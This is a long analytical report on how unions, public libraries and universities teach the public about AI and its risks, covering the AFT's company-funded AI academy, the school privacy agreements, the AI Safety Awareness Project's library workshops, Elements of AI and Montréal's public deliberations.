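Unions' case for doing this teaching rests partly on trust. *New Polling*, from the American union federation AFL-CIO, reports that unions were the only institution that more people trusted than distrusted, by a margin of 26 percentage points. Respondents also thought unions were more likely than employers or either political party to protect workers from AI. Independents ranked employers second, ahead of both parties.

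The AFL-CIO commissioned the poll to test its own programme and worked on it with the polling firm David Binder Research. The methods are in a separate memo, and the summary figures in the press release don't quite match. The AFL-CIO reports there that more than nine in ten people backed most of the proposed protections and more than three in four backed every one, but it also reports support "above 72%" for transparency, human oversight and a voice for workers. These figures may come from different questions. Either way, most people will agree that workers deserve protection when a pollster asks them that way.

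The finding on trust is more believable because independent polling supports it. In recent years about two thirds of Americans have told Gallup they approve of labour unions. But trusting a union to protect one's job is different from trusting it to explain how AI works, and the press release includes no findings on trust in unions to explain AI.

A good opening for a union class would be the finding that just 7% of people in work said their employer had told them how or when AI was monitoring them, while 70% said it had not. Some of the 70% may not be monitored by AI at all. A steward could ask management whether it uses AI monitoring, and the answer would give members something definite to discuss.

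### The teachers' academy

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) has the most ambitious union programme on AI, and the companies that make the technology pay for it. In July 2025 the AFT and its New York City branch, the United Federation of Teachers, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Microsoft, OpenAI Partner With AFT to Train Teachers on AI* (Klein, 2025) reports that the companies pledged the money over five years. The plan grew out of a partnership that Microsoft and the AFL-CIO announced in December 2023. Roy Bahat, a venture capitalist and AFT member, first proposed the academy and was to join its board.

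The academy aims to train 400,000 educators, about a tenth of the country's teachers, in five years and to reach 7.2 million students through them. Its budget, which also has to cover a training centre in Manhattan, works out at $57.50 per educator. That is less than half of what OSHA allowed per worker in the 1998 Massachusetts grant, even before adjusting for inflation. Webinars are cheap enough to make the target possible, but hands-on teaching for that many people would surely cost more.

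Actual enrolment is harder to establish. Share My Lesson's *National Academy for AI Instruction*, a page on the union's website for teaching materials, repeats the target but gives no count of people trained. The academy promised workshops, online courses and professional development credits. When the union announced it, hundreds of New York teachers were at a three-day training event that included six hours on AI, mostly on practical classroom uses. One teacher of deaf children praised the tools for helping her rephrase messages, and a colleague mentioned late-night lesson planning.

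The academy's plans also cover risk. *Share My Lesson* promises "honest guidance about the risks", and AFT's resolution *On the Formation of a National Academy for AI Instruction* names bias, invasion of privacy and threats to job security. Neither the launch announcement nor the union's answers to common questions mentions loss of control over advanced AI.

This is odd, given the other work of the union's president, Randi Weingarten. She helped to draft the Pro-Human AI Declaration and sat on a panel at the Washington assembly in September 2026. In a column published days later, AFT's *AI safety must be the priority* (2026), she urged officials to treat safety as seriously as innovation. A likely explanation for the gap between her politics and the academy's announcements is that teachers want help with tasks such as marking essays. The funders' influence is a less likely explanation, because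 OpenAI and Anthropic both warn publicly about catastrophic risk and would have little reason to keep it out of a course.

### What members objected to

Some of the union's members objected within weeks. In *An Open Letter to AFT President Randi Weingarten*, DeAngelis (2025) and Lauren Monaco, a fellow union representative in a New York school, wrote that ordinary members had had little say in the launch. They wanted the academy to teach about racial bias in AI systems, the low pay of the workers abroad who help train them and the environmental cost of data centres, but did not ask the union to close it. Kyle DeAngelis handed Weingarten the letter on 17 September, with a copy of *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao's critical book about OpenAI.

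On the same day, teachers' unions in Los Angeles and San Francisco went further and opposed the $23 million itself. California's state federation followed on 4 October. Its resolution (CFT, 2025) says the companies' money has created "a massive conflict of interest" for an organisation whose members may need to keep untested AI out of their classrooms or stop an employer from using it to replace them. The resolution quotes OpenAI's account of its $10 million contribution, which mentions equipping 400,000 educators to use AI. The federation also barred its staff and officers from helping with any AFT programme that the companies subsidise, unless its executive council approves, and asked the AFT to disclose its legal and financial agreements with the companies.

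AFT defends the partnership in its *National Academy for AI Instruction FAQs* (2025) as "strategic necessity, not blind trust". The union argues that AI is entering schools anyway and that the federal government doesn't want to hear from teachers, so a union that stays away will leave the decisions to others. It calls members' concerns valid and says it endorses no company. *United States* (2025), an article by Education International, the worldwide federation of teachers' unions, quotes Weingarten as saying that teachers were "choosing the GPS system, not the driverless car".

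The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The union is right that teachers will meet AI whether or not it runs an academy, and $23 million pays for training that members' dues might not have covered. But the Californian objection is about how the money affects the union. A teacher who wants to refuse a new tool will find it harder if their own union has taught 400,000 colleagues to use it, even if every lesson was accurate. The companies also gain an introduction from an organisation teachers trust, which they can't easily buy through advertising.

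The union could partly answer this objection by publishing the funding contracts and letting members without ties to the companies review the syllabus. It could also teach people when to refuse AI. A lesson on marking with a chatbot that covered when a teacher shouldn't use one would be fair risk education, whoever paid for it.

### The safety agreements

Microsoft, one of the union's funders, agreed on 9 September 2026 to a national standard on AI privacy and safety in schools, after what the AFT (2026) called "months of intense negotiations" with the company. Gioino (2026), in *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate*, reports that the standard contains ten enforceable protections. Microsoft may not sell student data, use it for advertising, or offer students companion chatbots, and it must report any breach within 72 hours. A person must review AI decisions, and a school district can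 cancel its contract and seek damages if the company breaks the rules. ABC News' *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* (2026) adds that outside auditors will check compliance.

Anthropic signed the pact on 10 November. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions, Anthropic sign binding AI safety and privacy pact for schools* (2026), which draws on the union's announcement, lists three main commitments: schools control student data, educators remain responsible for important decisions about students, and the company must explain in plain language how its products work, what they collect and where they fall short. Modan's *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (2026) reports that the terms took effect the same day and cover the company's existing agreements with school districts.

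The text of the agreement is narrower than the announcements. The union says the standard applies automatically to districts that use Claude for Teachers, Anthropic's product for educators. But the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) binds a company only for customers that have "opted in" and describes how districts can ask for the protections. The companies may be going further than the text requires. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said his company would apply the protections to every district it works with, whether or not the district did anything.

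The standard is also limited to products designed mainly for education and used under an agreement with a school. It excludes general-purpose tools for search, communication and office work, even if schools buy them. The standard therefore doesn't protect a pupil who uses an ordinary chatbot at home, and a good deal of schoolwork is done that way. The agreement lasts only two years unless both sides renew it in writing.

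Josh Golin, who runs the children's online safety group Fairplay, told the Associated Press that the provisions in the Microsoft agreement were meaningful but would work only if all the companies signed. Google, the largest supplier of technology to American schools, had not said whether it would. Golin also feared that schools would take a good privacy agreement as a sign that they should use the product, even though the agreement doesn't address whether AI belongs in classrooms. New York City and Los Angeles had just suspended student use of AI for a year, though New York's suspension applied only through the end of middle school.

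Some critics see the agreements as further proof of the conflict of interest. World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) attacks the union for signing with a company that funds its academy. The academy, also a party to the agreement, can remove a company from the standard for a serious breach, so it may have to remove one of its own funders. Districts can still enforce their own contracts without the academy's help, though.

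On balance, the agreements are evidence against the idea that the companies bought the union's obedience. In May 2026 the AFT also called for a ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools and on "social companion" chatbots for anyone under 16, which would take customers away from its funders. Neither the agreements nor the proposed bans fully answer the Californians, because most of these restrictions protect children, while the academy trains teachers. A harder test would come if teachers wanted to keep a funder's AI product out of their own work.

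The plain-language clause may be the most useful for public education. A company that must tell families where its product falls short has to write a short lesson on AI risk for every school that uses it. That could reach far more parents than evening workshops would. But the company writes the lesson, and parents may ignore it, as people often ignore privacy notices. A teacher who had been through the academy could go over it with them at a school meeting.

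### The split over data centres

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, divide unions more sharply than anything in the classroom. Building a large one can employ hundreds or even thousands of electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers. North America's Building Trades Unions, an alliance of construction unions, has partnered with OpenAI. For many of its members, AI has so far meant well-paid work.

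Other unions oppose new data centres or want to restrict them. Their members pay electricity bills and may live near the sites, but do not build the centres. In their letter to Weingarten, the New York teachers wrote that data centres were poisoning communities, draining water in drought areas and pushing up the price of power. At Penn State, policy experts from several unions discussed state and federal laws to protect communities from large data centres.

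Opponents often point out that a finished data centre employs few people. Construction workers can reasonably answer that every building job ends and that they live by moving from one site to the next, so they care more about whether another project follows. The town's residents, though, have to live with the power lines and the water use after the builders have left. A town could bargain over some of this by requiring union labour and making the company pay for its own electricity supply, but a drought or a polluted neighbourhood is harder to trade against wages.

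The AFL-CIO has members on both sides of disputes over data centres, and none of the eight Workers First principles deals with where the centres should go. The omission probably helps to hold the federation together, but it leaves little material for a national course on the part of the AI industry that many members can see for themselves. A local labour council is better placed to teach this. It can invite an electrician and a resident who opposes a proposed site, and go through that site's figures for permanent jobs, water and power.

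The split could also affect how unions treat catastrophic risk. A ban on superintelligence would probably reduce demand for the largest data centres, which gives construction unions a financial reason to oppose it that teachers and nurses don't have. An AI safety group that approaches a building trades local should expect members to ask early about the effect on their jobs, and it will need an answer that takes those jobs seriously.

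## Public libraries: workshops and staff training

Public libraries admit anyone, whereas unions mostly teach their own members. A library usually has a free room and staff who already help older people with computers. *Public Library Services for Strong Communities Report* (Goek, 2026) describes a Public Library Association survey from autumn 2025, which 1,896 American library systems answered. About 83% ran programmes for people aged 65 and over, and 70.5% helped that age group with technology. About 84% worked with a non-profit or community group, usually without a written agreement, so a small AI safety group can often get a room without much negotiation.

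Goek adds that partners benefit from the trust people place in the library. That trust is valuable to little-known groups, and it is also the main reason to choose partners carefully.

Libraries don't reach everyone equally. A weekday afternoon session mostly attracts retired people. They have good reason to learn about scams, but worry about AI has grown fastest among Americans under 30, many of whom are at work or in class then.

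### What libraries usually teach

Huang, Gascó-Hernandez and colleagues at the University at Albany searched for AI events in libraries between November 2023 and February 2024. Their paper, *Public libraries and their role in raising awareness about AI* (2024), sorts 105 events in the United States and Canada into five types: lectures and podcasts, hands-on workshops, seminars and conversations, exhibitions, and makerspaces (rooms with equipment for building things). Libraries ran most of the events with a partner.

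*Empowering Communities* (Huang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024), the team's longer report on the American programmes, describes many classes that taught people to use AI. Brooklyn Public Library showed job seekers how to write a CV with ChatGPT, and the San Mateo County Libraries in California taught hip-hop songwriting with it. Some programmes also covered harms, mostly bias, loss of privacy and misinformation. The most thorough course on these harms was probably a five-week one that the library in Queens, New York, ran with New York University in 2022. It covered how algorithms sort people in hiring and advertising, and what citizens could do about it. However, most programmes were single events, and few were aimed at the poorer or minority communities that biased software harms most.

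The researchers read library associations' publications, went through the websites of the Urban Libraries Council's 173 members, and then searched more widely online. The council's members are mostly big-city systems, so a typical library probably offered less. The data are also nearly three years old, but more recent evidence still shows libraries and their visitors favouring practical skills. Vershinin, in *Artificial Intelligence at the Library, One Workshop at a Time*, reports "huge demand" at a New Jersey library for a webinar series on using AI applications. At a town hall for librarians in January 2026, a participant who helped nursing students wrote in the chat that the students mostly wanted to use AI without getting false information or being accused of cheating, according to the transcript from the American Library Association (2026). The association's *Patron Training* page has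 material on practical uses and careers, with material on AI safety promised for later.

Some librarians hope their classes will make people more comfortable with AI, which is a different goal from that of an AI safety group. In Route Fifty's *How libraries can help the public engage with AI*, Sam Helmick, president of the American Library Association, says that residents who understand AI may be more open to their government's use of it.

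### One workshop from start to finish

The AI Safety Awareness Project, an American non-profit that relies on volunteers, seems to have brought education about AI risk to more libraries than any other group. The project's *AI Safety Workshop Series April 27* (2025) describes its standard workshop as a 90-minute session with a short talk, live demonstrations and forecasting exercises. The project's slides from a January 2026 session for Illinois library staff, *AI Safety & Libraries*, follow much the same pattern in more detail.

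The presenter starts with definitions and a short history of AI, then goes through the harms it already causes. A live demonstration from CivAI shows how AI could make existing problems worse. CivAI is the non-profit whose co-founder attended the New Orleans meeting.

Next, the presenter asks participants to forecast what percentage of Americans will personally know someone targeted by an AI-enabled scam by the end of 2028. After they guess, the next slide gives the "Actual Market/Community Answer", which is 85%. This is a good exercise because people who have committed to a number want to know why others chose a different one. But 85% is only a forecast too, and the link under it goes to a different question, so nobody in the room could check where it came from.

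In the second half, on the future of AI, the presenter compares AI-generated video from 2023 and 2025, explains that the leading companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and asks when somebody will first announce it. The slide gives the date as 13 December 2027 and links to a question about "weakly general" AI on Metaculus, a forecasting competition website. A system would meet that question's criteria by passing a few set tests, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The slides define AGI as a system with the intelligence of a median human, which is a much higher bar. Metaculus has a separate question with harder tests, for which forecasters have tended to give later dates. A presenter could easily show both questions to teach the class how much the date depends on the definition.

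The session ends with common questions from library visitors and a link to a survey. The project doesn't seem to have published the results.

### From energy use to superintelligence

The slides cover present harms before the pace of progress and superintelligence. They begin with energy and water use, then move to bias, privacy, misinformation and the concentration of power. This order is sensible for a mixed audience, since people whose electricity bills have just risen may not want to start with human extinction. The slides also avoid the dispute between people focused on present harms and those focused on catastrophic risk by treating both as parts of one problem.

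One slide explicitly links present harms to future risks, calling the loss of privacy an "early indicator that we're not on a good path". The Bletchley letter made a similar link, which is reasonable where the harm and the risk depend on the same institutions. That isn't true of every harm on the list, though. A data centre's water use is very little evidence of whether people will lose control of AI, but worry about one could easily make a listener worry about the other.

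Several statements are too simple, and a well-informed visitor could challenge a librarian who repeated them. The worst is that AI systems are a "black box" and "no one knows how they work". Engineers know exactly what calculations a language model performs and how they trained it. But they mostly can't explain why billions of learned numbers produce a particular answer, although researchers have worked out parts of this. The accurate version is still worrying and is no harder to explain.

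The same slide states that AI is "NOT software" and is "grown not engineered". A language model does run as software, though nobody writes its behaviour line by line. Even with that correction, the statement doesn't fit Deep Blue, one of the talk's examples, because IBM's engineers largely programmed that chess computer by hand.

The material on the future is more one-sided than wrong. A slide headed "AGI may come soon" gives predictions by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ranging from 2027 to ten years away. They know a lot about the subject, but such predictions also help them raise money, and the slide has no forecast from outside the industry. Another slide shows AI designing better AI, round after round, until it reaches superintelligence. Researchers disagree about whether each round would speed up the next, or whether a shortage of computing power and the time experiments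 take would slow the process. The slides do stress that neither AGI nor superintelligence is inevitable.

Librarians also practise responding to sceptical visitors. The slides list objections such as "AI is just hype", "Isn't AI just autocomplete?" and "Can we just turn off AI?", but leave the answers to the presenter and participants. The talk's example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, partly answers the charge of hype, because the system largely solved a problem biologists had worked on for decades. A good reply would also ask what the visitor means by hype. The visitor may think that AI doesn't work, which is hard to maintain now, or that investors are paying too much for AI companies, which could be true even if the technology is as powerful as the project fears.

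### How far the workshops have spread

The project has moved from single branches to whole library systems in a little over a year.

| Date | Place | Event |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Chicago | 10 branch workshops, 6 of them for older adults |
| September–November 2025 | Chicago | 13 more, 6 of them for older adults |
| October–November 2025 | Seattle | 4 workshops for older adults, one of which the library cancelled |
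| January 2026 | Illinois | Online training for library staff |
| April 2026 | Oakland | Workshop at the main library |
| April–May 2026 | Hawaii | "AI Safety Week", with events on four islands |
| August 2026 | Charlotte, North Carolina | Workshop at a regional library |
| September 2026 | Delaware and Rhode Island | Training for library staff |

The Chicago Public Library held some sessions in neighbourhoods such as North Austin and South Chicago, where most residents are Black or Latino. The Albany researchers had found few programmes for such communities. The Hawaii State Public Library System's *Hawai‘i AI Safety Week* (2026) promoted a session on scams and fraud for *kūpuna*, or elders. The AI Safety Awareness Project's *AI Safety Week O’ahu Events* (2026) credits more than ten local partners.

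Demand is harder to judge. The Chicago and Seattle public libraries both announced their autumn series "by popular demand", in almost the same sentence, so the project may well have drafted both announcements. Chicago's decision to schedule 13 more workshops after the first ten is better evidence of demand.

In January 2026 the AI Safety Awareness Project counted more than 50 workshops and more than 1,000 library visitors, or about 20 people per session. It doesn't seem to have published a newer total. Some sessions appear to be much smaller, based on its sign-up pages. The page for *Where is AI in 2025 and Where is it Going?* at an Austin branch lists four attendees, and the page for a 2026 session at Boston's central library lists ten. These counts leave out anyone who walked in or registered through the library. A virtual workshop series in 2026 drew 121 people, about as many as six average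 library sessions. But it is easy to stop listening to a video call, and people who find an online workshop on AI may already be interested in the subject.

Even if each of the country's 9,217 public library systems held one workshop for 20 people, only about 184,000 people would attend, or roughly one in 1,850 Americans. Volunteers couldn't visit all those libraries, which is a good reason for the project to train librarians.

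### Asking librarians to lead

The January session in Illinois had 300 places and was free for staff of member libraries, according to the Illinois Heartland Library System. If 300 librarians had attended and one in ten had run a session for 20 people, those sessions would have reached 600 people. Librarians also answer questions at the desk every day, and a trained librarian may do more good there than at an event, though nobody is likely to count those conversations.

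Rhode Island offered longer training to fewer people. The Office of Library and Information Services' *Libraries and AI Safety* (2026) had 18 places and ran from 9.30 to 4, with time to work through conversations that staff might have with visitors. One of its aims was to prepare staff to lead discussion groups. A full day seems about right for that, but each library has to find someone to cover the desk.

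The most ambitious plan is "AI Safety Conversations", a coalition of libraries, library associations and AI safety education groups. Andres Ramirez, who runs the project's partnerships, presented it to librarians in a September webinar, described in WebJunction's *Intentional AI conversations at your library* (2026). Libraries that join get free discussion guides and weekly support calls. The AI Safety Awareness Project's *Libraries at the Forefront of AI* set a goal for October 2026 of hundreds of staff leading hundreds of conversations across the country. The organisers kept the event "unofficial" because they feared that high expectations would discourage staff. No count of the conversations that took place seems to be public yet.

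The AI Safety Awareness Project's discussion guides range from "Child Safety & AI" to "The AI Takeover: Who Controls our Future?", and the project reassures staff that they don't need to "know all the answers about AI". This is reasonable for a talk about children and chatbots, where the parents in the room know a lot, but less convincing for one about an AI takeover. A librarian who can't tell a widely held view from a fringe one can't correct the guide, so the audience gets the project's account with the librarian's authority behind it.

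Many libraries could do little more than follow a guide. A survey of 913 library workers, reported in the Public Library Association's *New Report Examines Evolving Role Of Public Libraries In Media Literacy* (2026), found that limited capacity was holding back their work on media literacy. OCLC's *Insider insights what 698 library leaders are telling us about AI* reports that a library's size largely determines whether it has the time, staff and money to act on AI, and that small public libraries are in an especially difficult position. Federal money is also unreliable. The Institute of Museum and Library Services, which paid for the Albany research, cancelled many grants in 2025 after President Trump ordered deep cuts to it, and restored them only after a court ruled against the government.

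### Can a group with a view supply the course?

The AI Safety Awareness Project also publishes as the AI Safety Awareness Foundation. Its page *Volunteer opportunities with the AI Safety Awareness* states that AI without proper safeguards will harm the majority of people, and that a better informed public is the first step towards better legislation. The reading list it gave the Seattle library, which Emily B. posted on the library's blog, includes nothing arguing that catastrophe is unlikely. Its three items are, in order, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone; *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress; and Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI*, which is about present harms.

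Under the Library Bill of Rights, American librarians' long-standing statement of policy, libraries should provide information on all points of view and lend their meeting rooms regardless of a group's beliefs. The project therefore has as much right to a room as a chess club or a political party. It is harder to decide how far the library should endorse the course and commit staff to it.

Seattle's public library announced its workshops as a partnership in 2025. For a 2026 workshop at its Magnolia branch, however, the AI Safety Awareness Project's *Understanding AI* (2026) includes a notice that the library does not host, sponsor or endorse the event. The change may only reflect a different type of booking, but visitors can tell from the notice whose opinions they will hear. Such a notice wouldn't make sense if a librarian were leading the discussion, and one of the introductory guides is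 called "Why Are We Sprinting Off The AI Cliff?".

Supporters can argue that every course on AI has a slant. A class on writing a CV with ChatGPT, for example, assumes that people should use ChatGPT. Some librarians openly reject neutrality about technology. In *Refusal as Instruction* (2026), Cyrus, who works at the public library in Bangor, Maine, calls neutrality a "myth" and argues that libraries should help people reject a technology as readily as they help them adopt one. The Library Freedom Project, a network of librarians, will run "A Skeptic's Guide to AI" or "I Didn't Ask For This AI" for other libraries (*Critical AI Literacy (CAIL) Programs*, 2026). Silberling's *Librarians are hosting viral ‘Avoiding AI’ workshops* describes a Philadelphia librarian showing his audience how to turn off the AI on their phones. The library in Eugene, Oregon, designed its own opt-out workshop and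 held it in November 2026 (Heffron, *Eugene library holds workshop to educate public on how to opt out*, 2026).

Supporters can add that few libraries have anyone who could write a course on advanced AI, and that people who volunteer to teach a subject usually care about it. Libraries already let health charities teach about disease.

Critics reasonably object to the comparison with health charities because doctors agree that smoking causes cancer, while AI researchers disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. A visitor can't tell from one evening's talk whether a claim is settled or disputed. The project also hopes its audience will influence legislation. People may trust what it teaches because they trust the library, even if nobody there has checked the slides. Someone with a technical background could have caught the error about "no one knows how they work" in a few minutes.

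On balance, a library can reasonably host these workshops as long as it says who is teaching and what those teachers want. It should be stricter about courses its own staff lead. At a minimum, it should have someone independent read the material and add the main counterarguments.

Delaware Libraries (2026) tries to balance the sources. Its August 2026 update for staff lists the AI Safety Awareness Project's training alongside a recorded course by Cyrus on "Breaking Up with Big Tech" and hands-on classes in using chatbots. Delaware Libraries acknowledges that much of the discussion is "politically charged" and that staff owe every visitor good information. The mixture is useful because the suppliers disagree. The sceptics' courses aim to cut through AI's hype, while the safety project warns that AI may become too powerful to control. But a visitor who comes to only one session will hear only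 one side. Spending ten minutes of each session on the disagreement would serve that visitor better.

Libraries can also get the course from a university. The University of Michigan's *AI Guardrails Panel* was a discussion meant for livestreaming across the state, with a toolkit for public libraries to follow and support from the American Library Association. A university can check technical claims more easily than a branch library can. Libraries may still need to consider the speakers' viewpoints, since one of them was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind a law on AI safety.

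In Europe, librarians have helped to write the material. The Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural organisation, led a project called LIBRA.I., which began in November 2024 and was due to run for two years. Its partners were the city library of Łódź in Poland, the Muntpunt library in Brussels, the National Library of Latvia and FARI, an AI institute in Brussels. *Methodology Handbook* (Veckalne, Bartłomiejczyk and colleagues, 2026) presents the resulting method, which uses AI to teach people to judge media and information. This is closer to AI literacy than to teaching about catastrophic risk. A small library could never have paid for two years of such work, but the licence lets any library copy and adapt the handbook. A branch with one librarian could add a section on loss of control and leave out whatever its visitors don't need.

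A library without a trainer can also put up an exhibition. University librarians have shared the materials for one called "Supercharged by AI", first within Britain and then worldwide, according to *Libraries and AI in Practice*, a set of resources from the international library federation IFLA. Posters need no trained staff and can stay up all week, but visitors may have no one to answer their questions. Libraries in Montréal have involved visitors more actively by hosting public deliberations on how society should govern AI.

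## Universities: open courses, public deliberation and citizen science

When Montréal libraries held deliberations on AI, they provided the rooms and the Université de Montréal provided most of the rest, including the experts, the discussion material and many of the students who helped run the tables. Few other coalition members could do that. Journalists and legislators also tend to take university staff seriously.

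American public universities also have extension services, which employ local agents to bring research to farmers, families and youth clubs. An agent who already gives talks on household budgeting could easily add one on cloned voices. Some universities, including Penn State, run labour schools.

### Why academics seldom teach the public

Most academics earn promotion through research papers and grants, which public events at libraries don't produce. Keeping an old course up to date earns even less credit. The University of Graz was the partner for the Austrian version of Elements of AI, a free online course from Finland. Aschemann reports in *Open Online Course Elements of AI* that nobody is actively maintaining that version and that the provider wants a new Austrian partner. She doesn't explain why, but it is easy for a university to stop maintaining another university's course.

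Linköping University in Sweden partly solved this problem by giving university credits for the same course, which made public education part of its ordinary teaching. According to Heintz and Roos (2021) in *Elements of AI*, a lecturer at first spent about 10% of their time on the course and an assistant about 60%. Once the university had automated most of the administration, a master's student working one day a week could handle most of the daily work for thousands of students a year.

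Ties to AI companies are another obstacle. Arizona State University became OpenAI's first university partner in 2024, and California State University agreed a year later to provide ChatGPT to more than 460,000 students. Lecturers at either university can still criticise OpenAI in public, but the university may be reluctant to publicise talks that do so.

Experts also disagree about the largest risks. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks. Bengio and Hinton now warn that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun thinks such fears are badly mistaken. An organiser who invites only one of them is therefore also choosing which view the audience hears.

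It is also unclear who speaks for a university. Administrators sign contracts with AI companies, but campus workers in Arizona have written an open letter opposing university adoption of AI. Neither the contracts nor the letter shows what most staff think. A church or union that "partners with a university" is usually working with one department or a few researchers, and its publicity should name them.

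### Elements of AI: two million sign-ups

The University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor launched Elements of AI in May 2018. Reaktor's education business, now called MinnaLearn, still runs it with the university and sells AI training to companies on the same website. The public course has six chapters and takes 30 to 60 hours. It has no video because its makers think text is easier to skim and reread. Learners answer 25 questions, some in their own words. They grade one another's written answers before a teacher makes the final decision.

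Elements of AI now reports more than two million sign-ups from over 170 countries, though the completion figures are older. About 40% of participants are women, more than double the average for computer science courses, and Aschemann says a quarter are over 45.

| Group | Number who started or registered | Share who finished |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, to May 2021 | Over 680,000 | 11.9% |
| European Union, spring 2021 | 244,902 | 15.9% |
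| Swedish version, to 2021 | 33,184 | 19.4% |
| Registered for credit at Linköping, 2019–2020 | 5,420 | 48% |
| All courses on the edX platform, 2017–2018 | – | 3.1% |

The comparison with edX somewhat favors Elements of AI, because edX also offers long technical courses. The high rate at Linköping doesn't show that credits motivate people to finish, because students could complete the online course before registering. Still, if 11.9% of the two million finish, that is about 240,000 people, whereas one 90-minute workshop in every American library system would reach about 184,000.

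The course has fallen well short of its goal in Europe, where Finland paid to offer it in the EU's languages and wanted to train 1% of EU citizens. *Elements of AI online course now available in 21 EU countries*, an article from Finland's national AI research centre, FCAI, put enrolment at 0.055% of the population in 2021. The same article quotes the university's rector as saying that about 2% of Finns had completed the course. She probably meant enrolment, since 2% would be some 110,000 people and Heintz and Roos counted just over 80,000 finishers worldwide at about that time.

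Linköping's credit students ranged in age from 18 to 83, with an average of 33. They had to pass a short test under their own names, which is better evidence of knowledge than most public events provide. But they took no test before the course, so nobody can tell how much they already knew. The published profiles also leave out income and schooling, so it is unclear how many learners rarely took courses.

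### What those learners read about risk

*The societal implications of AI*, one of the six chapters of Elements of AI, covers biased algorithms, faked evidence, loss of privacy and changes to work. Some of it is very good. For example, it critiques a famous estimate that 47% of American jobs were at risk from automation, and explains how such a precise number can rest on subjective guesses. Other parts are badly out of date. The chapter still says that cloned voices have "a notable robotic tone", which could leave learners worse prepared for a scam call than if they had skipped the page.

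An earlier section of the course, on predicting the future, was copied out in full by a blogger in 2018 (coronasdk, in *About predicting the future*). Under the heading "the Terminator isn't coming", it dismissed scenarios of human extinction as science fiction. It argued that superintelligence would not emerge by accident from methods built for narrow tasks. That was a fair point about the AI of the time, but several companies are now trying to build general AI on purpose, and the course itself accepted that human-level AI was possible.

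They also argued that an AI system trying to improve itself would face harder and harder problems and lack the resources that human society gives its scientists. This is still a serious objection to the runaway progress shown on the library slides.

Their weakest argument concerned a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent system, told to make paper clips, turns the Earth into a paper clip factory. The writers replied that so clever a system would realise nobody wanted this. It surely would, but a system can understand what people want without being motivated to do it, just as a dishonest salesman often knows what his customer wants and sells him something else.

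The dismissive tone was deliberate. Teemu Roos, the Helsinki professor who leads the teaching, has called the course a "science-based vaccination" against hype. In *Between myths and reality artificial intelligence needs to be taught*, published by the Lithuanian university KTU, he explained that Finland's government wanted decisions based on facts rather than science fiction. Other courses have taken a similar approach. The Open University's *Assuming AI is possible, what happens next?* contrasts clear-headed warnings about AI with "more exaggerated" media reports of existential threats.

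MinnaLearn's *Looking to the future of trustworthy AI*, part of a separate, later course, cites a survey in which machine learning researchers gave a median 5% chance that advanced AI would cause "extremely bad" outcomes. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier advice to forget about the Terminator.

The worry that the library workshops relied on the public's trust in libraries also applies to the University of Helsinki's course, which leaned the other way on AI risk and has had far more readers.

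### Montréal: debating the year 2025 in 2018

The Université de Montréal wanted the public to help write a set of principles for AI. In November 2017 it published a draft based on seven values that experts had suggested, and in February 2018 it began consulting the public on the draft. Montréal Declaration Responsible AI's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI* reports 15 workshops in three months, with more than 500 citizens, experts and representatives of interested groups. Some were short "citizen cafés" and others lasted a full day. Montréal Declaration Responsible AI's *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)* lists several public libraries, a museum in Québec City and Haïti House among the venues.

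Each workshop began with a talk on what AI is, its ethical problems and what the organisers wanted from participants. People then sat at tables of five to eight with a facilitator and discussed a story set in 2025. In one story, a school used an AI assistant called AlterEgo to detect learning disabilities. Participants asked who could see the data and whether a child would have to live with that "profile" throughout school. In another, a smart refrigerator sent a couple's eating habits to their health insurer, and someone asked whether a night of burgers and fries would raise their premiums.

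Finally, each group had to propose remedies. The group discussing AlterEgo wanted digital literacy training for teachers, pupils and parents, while the refrigerator group wanted an overhaul of Québec's consumer protection law. This step makes the exercise more demanding than an ordinary discussion, because people have to decide who should do what about the things they dislike.

*Les délibérations en un coup d'œil* (Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable, 2018) gives interim results from 45 discussion tables. Participants most often put responsibility first, followed by autonomy and privacy. All the tables agreed on the need for legal measures, training for everyone and independent bodies to oversee AI. Participants also raised several issues that the experts' seven values had covered poorly or not at all. Most of these appear in the final *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development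 of Artificial Intelligence* (Montréal Declaration Responsible AI, 2018).

| What participants raised | What the final declaration contains |
|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment | A new principle on sustainable development |
| Discrimination and economic inequality, both previously under "justice" | Separate principles on diversity and equity |
| Whether people can rely on AI systems | A new principle of prudence, with safety tests before sale |
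| Being able to understand a decision and challenge it | No separate principle, but rules on explaining decisions under "democratic participation" |
| A human should make the final decision | A rule to that effect, "where time and circumstance permit" |
| Training for everyone | A clause on digital and media literacy under "autonomy" |

The seven values became ten principles. This is stronger evidence of influence than most consultations produce, though the experts might have made some of the changes anyway. A principle on the environment, for instance, would have been an obvious addition in 2018. The participants had also chosen to come, and some were experts themselves, so their priorities can't be assumed to represent those of Québec as a whole.

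The declaration's warning against AI that creates dependence by imitating human characteristics has aged well, as it came years before companion chatbots became a public worry. The declaration says much less about catastrophic risk. It says that only humans should decide to kill, and that developers should restrict access to dangerous algorithms when serious misuse is likely. But the five sectors for discussion were education, health, work, smart cities and justice, and people who spend a day discussing a smart refrigerator are unlikely to ask who could switch off a superintelligent system. By choosing the stories, the organisers decided much of what the public would worry about.

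The 14 researchers behind the declaration included Bengio and Joëlle Pineau, a McGill professor who ran Facebook's AI laboratory in Montréal. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the philosopher who led the project, later told a parliamentary committee that companies "must stop wanting to write the ethical principles" in place of citizens and experts (openparliament.ca). A sceptical participant could reasonably have asked about Pineau's role, although including one company researcher among 14 isn't the same as letting a company write the rules.

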